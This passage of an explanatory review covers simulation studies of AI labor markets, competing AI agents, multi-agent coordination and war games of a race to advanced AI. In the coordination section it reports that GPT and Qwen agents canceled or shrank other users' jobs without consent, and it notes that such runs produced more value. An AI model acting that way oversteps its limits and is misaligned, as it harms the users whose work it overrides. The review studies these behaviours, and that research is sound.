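
Making AI more expensive increases unemployment in this model:

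| Cost of AI, as a share of the human wage | Rise in unemployment | People dismissed per run | Positions at firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.1 points | 22 | 312 |
| 80% | 7.0 points | 22 | 297 |
| 90% | 7.5 points | 0 | 290 |
| 100% | 9.2 points | 0 | 277 |

Cheap AI encourages firms to expand, which also creates openings for people. When AI costs as much as a person, firms prefer the person, but AI fills the many openings that have no human applicant yet. A tax that raised the cost of AI from 70% to 100% of the human wage would therefore more than double the rise in unemployment. Laws against dismissal would help when AI was cheap but would do nothing at equal cost, because firms would then not be dismissing anyone.

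Fofanah keeps wages fixed and describes the model's numbers as stylized, so these results are not a good basis for setting a tax. They are also weak evidence against full automation. The AI systems never become more capable, and their share of jobs rises steadily during the simulation, so a longer run might have ended with a larger share.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulates a market in which AI agents compete only with one another. In each round, an agent can bid for jobs or train to improve its skills, and its past work determines its reputation. Because agents can do several jobs at once, those with the best reputations can take a large share of the work. When all jobs require the same skill, a single agent can dominate the market, and the Gini coefficient is 0.70. With 64 kinds of job and a separate reputation for each, it falls to 0.24.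 The agents in this test acted at random, so the concentration came from the market's rules rather than the agents' strategies.

This supports the view that one actor need not take over, as long as success in one kind of work does not carry over to others. But a general-purpose AI system that was good at one job would probably be good at many, which would bring the market closer to the single-skill version.

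In another test, Chiu and colleagues used language models as the agents and published the winning bids after each round. The agents undercut one another and spent less time training than when bids stayed secret. Openness helped rivals hold back in several race models, but here it intensified price competition.

### Many agents or one coordinator

Companies already let people delegate tasks to AI agents, so researchers can test some questions about competition and central control directly. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Their 77 scenarios covered a shared computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. None had enough of the shared resource to satisfy everyone separately. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when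 the separate agents could send one another messages:

| Task | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software changes, share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, share of urgent cases handled successfully | 84% | 71% |

In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator fulfilled a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

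The separate agents varied in how aggressively they took resources. With the shared computing budget, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. The GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value overall, although the users who lost their jobs on the system would probably have been unhappy.

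Paliskara and colleagues found remedies for the teams' poor results other than putting one system in charge. With the computing budget, teams of four and eight Claude agents did better than the single coordinator when they had a leader instructed to rank jobs by value. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%.

The right remedy depended on the task. For group orders and bookings, letting only a leader check out made almost no difference, but blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages helped much more. When Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed, blocking checkout this way raised the success rate from 46% to 73%.

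Separate agents can therefore coordinate without a single system making every decision. But the experimenters could impose rules on all of the agents, and the users' wishes left room for compromise. Bostrom's argument for a singleton is about rival powers with nobody above them to impose such rules.

### Playing out a race to advanced AI

War games let people try moves that a modeler did not think of. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical game had 8 to 12 players in four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. In each turn, a team divided its research effort among AI projects and chose two other actions, such as passing a law or spying on a rival. Teams could keep some of their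 choices secret. A facilitator decided what happened, often by rolling dice.

At least 39 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance. Five took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people worry about AI risk. Yet no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game.

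Companies often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves. Agreements to slow down were rare, and at least one important party usually broke them in secret. Often, more than one team reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, so the race did not necessarily produce a single winner.

Most formal models of AI races leave out moves that were common in the war games. Teams stole AI systems or research secrets in every game, which could erase a lead overnight. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. A model in which one country outgrows the rest without interference omits the risk that the others will attack before they fall further behind.

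The games went better when governments coordinated early or paused development before reaching the most advanced systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see guaranteeing each side's autonomy as critical, since a government that expects to keep its independence has less reason to attack. In the one-shot models, leaving more for the loser can encourage restraint for a similar reason.

Many of the recurring patterns, however, reflect the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, and made technology progress faster than they expected it to in reality. The facilitators made American players pass extra tests before they could nationalize a company, so the finding that nationalization is easier in China partly reflects this rule. After some agreements, the facilitators also secretly asked each party whether it wanted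 to cheat, which may have prompted players to consider it.

The refusal to delay deployment is harder to explain this way, because players had the option. But teams had victory conditions, and a team that waited on the final turn might have given up its chance to win. The three facilitators also helped design the game, wrote the paper and shared their experiences with one another. They filled in standard reports for only 17 of the 43 games. The results can help find dangers that a formal model leaves out, but they cannot show how likely those dangers are.

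### What skeptics say about simulations

Critics of agent-based models worry that modelers have too much freedom in choosing the details. For example, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates AI companies, funders, regulators and the media. It represents the media as one outlet whose coverage is optimistic, skeptical or in crisis, and it leaves out deals in which cloud companies exchange computing credits for shares. These simplifications may not matter for the paper's question, but every simulation of this kind requires dozens of similar choices.

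Testing every combination of settings soon becomes impossible. Ten settings with five plausible values each give almost 10 million combinations. Cimpeanu and colleagues averaged 250 runs for each result on a scale-free network, and at that rate, testing every combination would take about 2.4 billion runs. A modeler who tests only a few combinations could easily miss one that reverses the result.

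It can also be hard to tell which rule caused an outcome. Axtell and Farmer point out that each run shows only that certain starting conditions and rules are enough to produce a result. Different rules might have produced it too. *Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2022) adds that formality gave the method little advantage in economics, which was already highly mathematical.

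Modelers can reduce the problem by changing one rule at a time. For example, Cimpeanu and colleagues divided payoffs by the number of links, and Fofanah fixed the number of positions. This kind of robustness analysis is often easier in code than with equations because the modeler does not have to find a new solution by hand.

Another objection comes from the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people change their behavior when a government changes its policy. If simulated households follow fixed rules, they may go on working just as much after a large tax increase. *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by letting agents learn. In one example, households learn how much to work and save under different taxes, while a simulated government learns which taxes make them better off. Households have higher average well-being under the resulting taxes than under no tax, partly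 because they work less and consume more.

These households try to maximize their own well-being, and the method searches for an approximate equilibrium between them and the government. Making agents adaptive can therefore bring back assumptions that advocates of simulation hoped to avoid. Language models could also replace fixed rules, but Pham and colleagues found that the effect of adding a third, fourth or fifth player to an AI race varied between models.

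The main answer to the complaint about free choices is calibration, which means choosing a model's settings to match real data. *Advances in the agent-based modeling of economic and social behavior* (Steinbacher, Raddant and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods for doing this. But Axtell and Farmer say that efforts to base each agent's behavior on detailed data are "still in their infancy", and there are no data for many questions about advanced AI.

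*Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. It simulates the American labor market for about 78 years, with a wave of automation in 464 occupations after 30 years. Since nobody has observed such a wave, the estimation method is tested on artificial data from the same model. Such a test can show whether the method recovers the right settings when the model is correct, but not whether the model is correct.

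### Which advice changes

The clearest reversal is that cheaper AI threatens fewer jobs in Fofanah's simulation, because firms expand, whereas it threatens more in a simple model where people and machines are substitutes. A government considering a tax on AI workers should therefore find out how much firms would grow if their costs fell, and how far wages would adjust.

War games also put more emphasis on security. An agreement that limits each side's own research could fail if one side steals the other's models, and a country with a large lead might have to defend that lead against attack. Most formal race models leave out both problems, so they yield no advice on them.

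Other advice changes only in degree. Hubs can shrink the range of risks at which a short race needs regulation, and a variety of jobs can reduce concentration among AI agents, but neither result rules out a corner solution. In the simulated markets, corner solutions become less likely only under particular assumptions, such as skills that do not transfer between jobs.

The advice to verify agreements still holds, since players in the war games often broke agreements even when they understood the danger. The advice to give the losing side something worth keeping also holds, although the facilitators' impressions that support it are not strong evidence.

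The case for regulating safety in short races also holds. A regulator could rely on hubs to provide some of that safety only with evidence that hubs win a separate prize in each race. Without that evidence, the results for the complete network are a better starting point, because they barely change on a lattice or when developers' payoffs no longer grow with their number of links.
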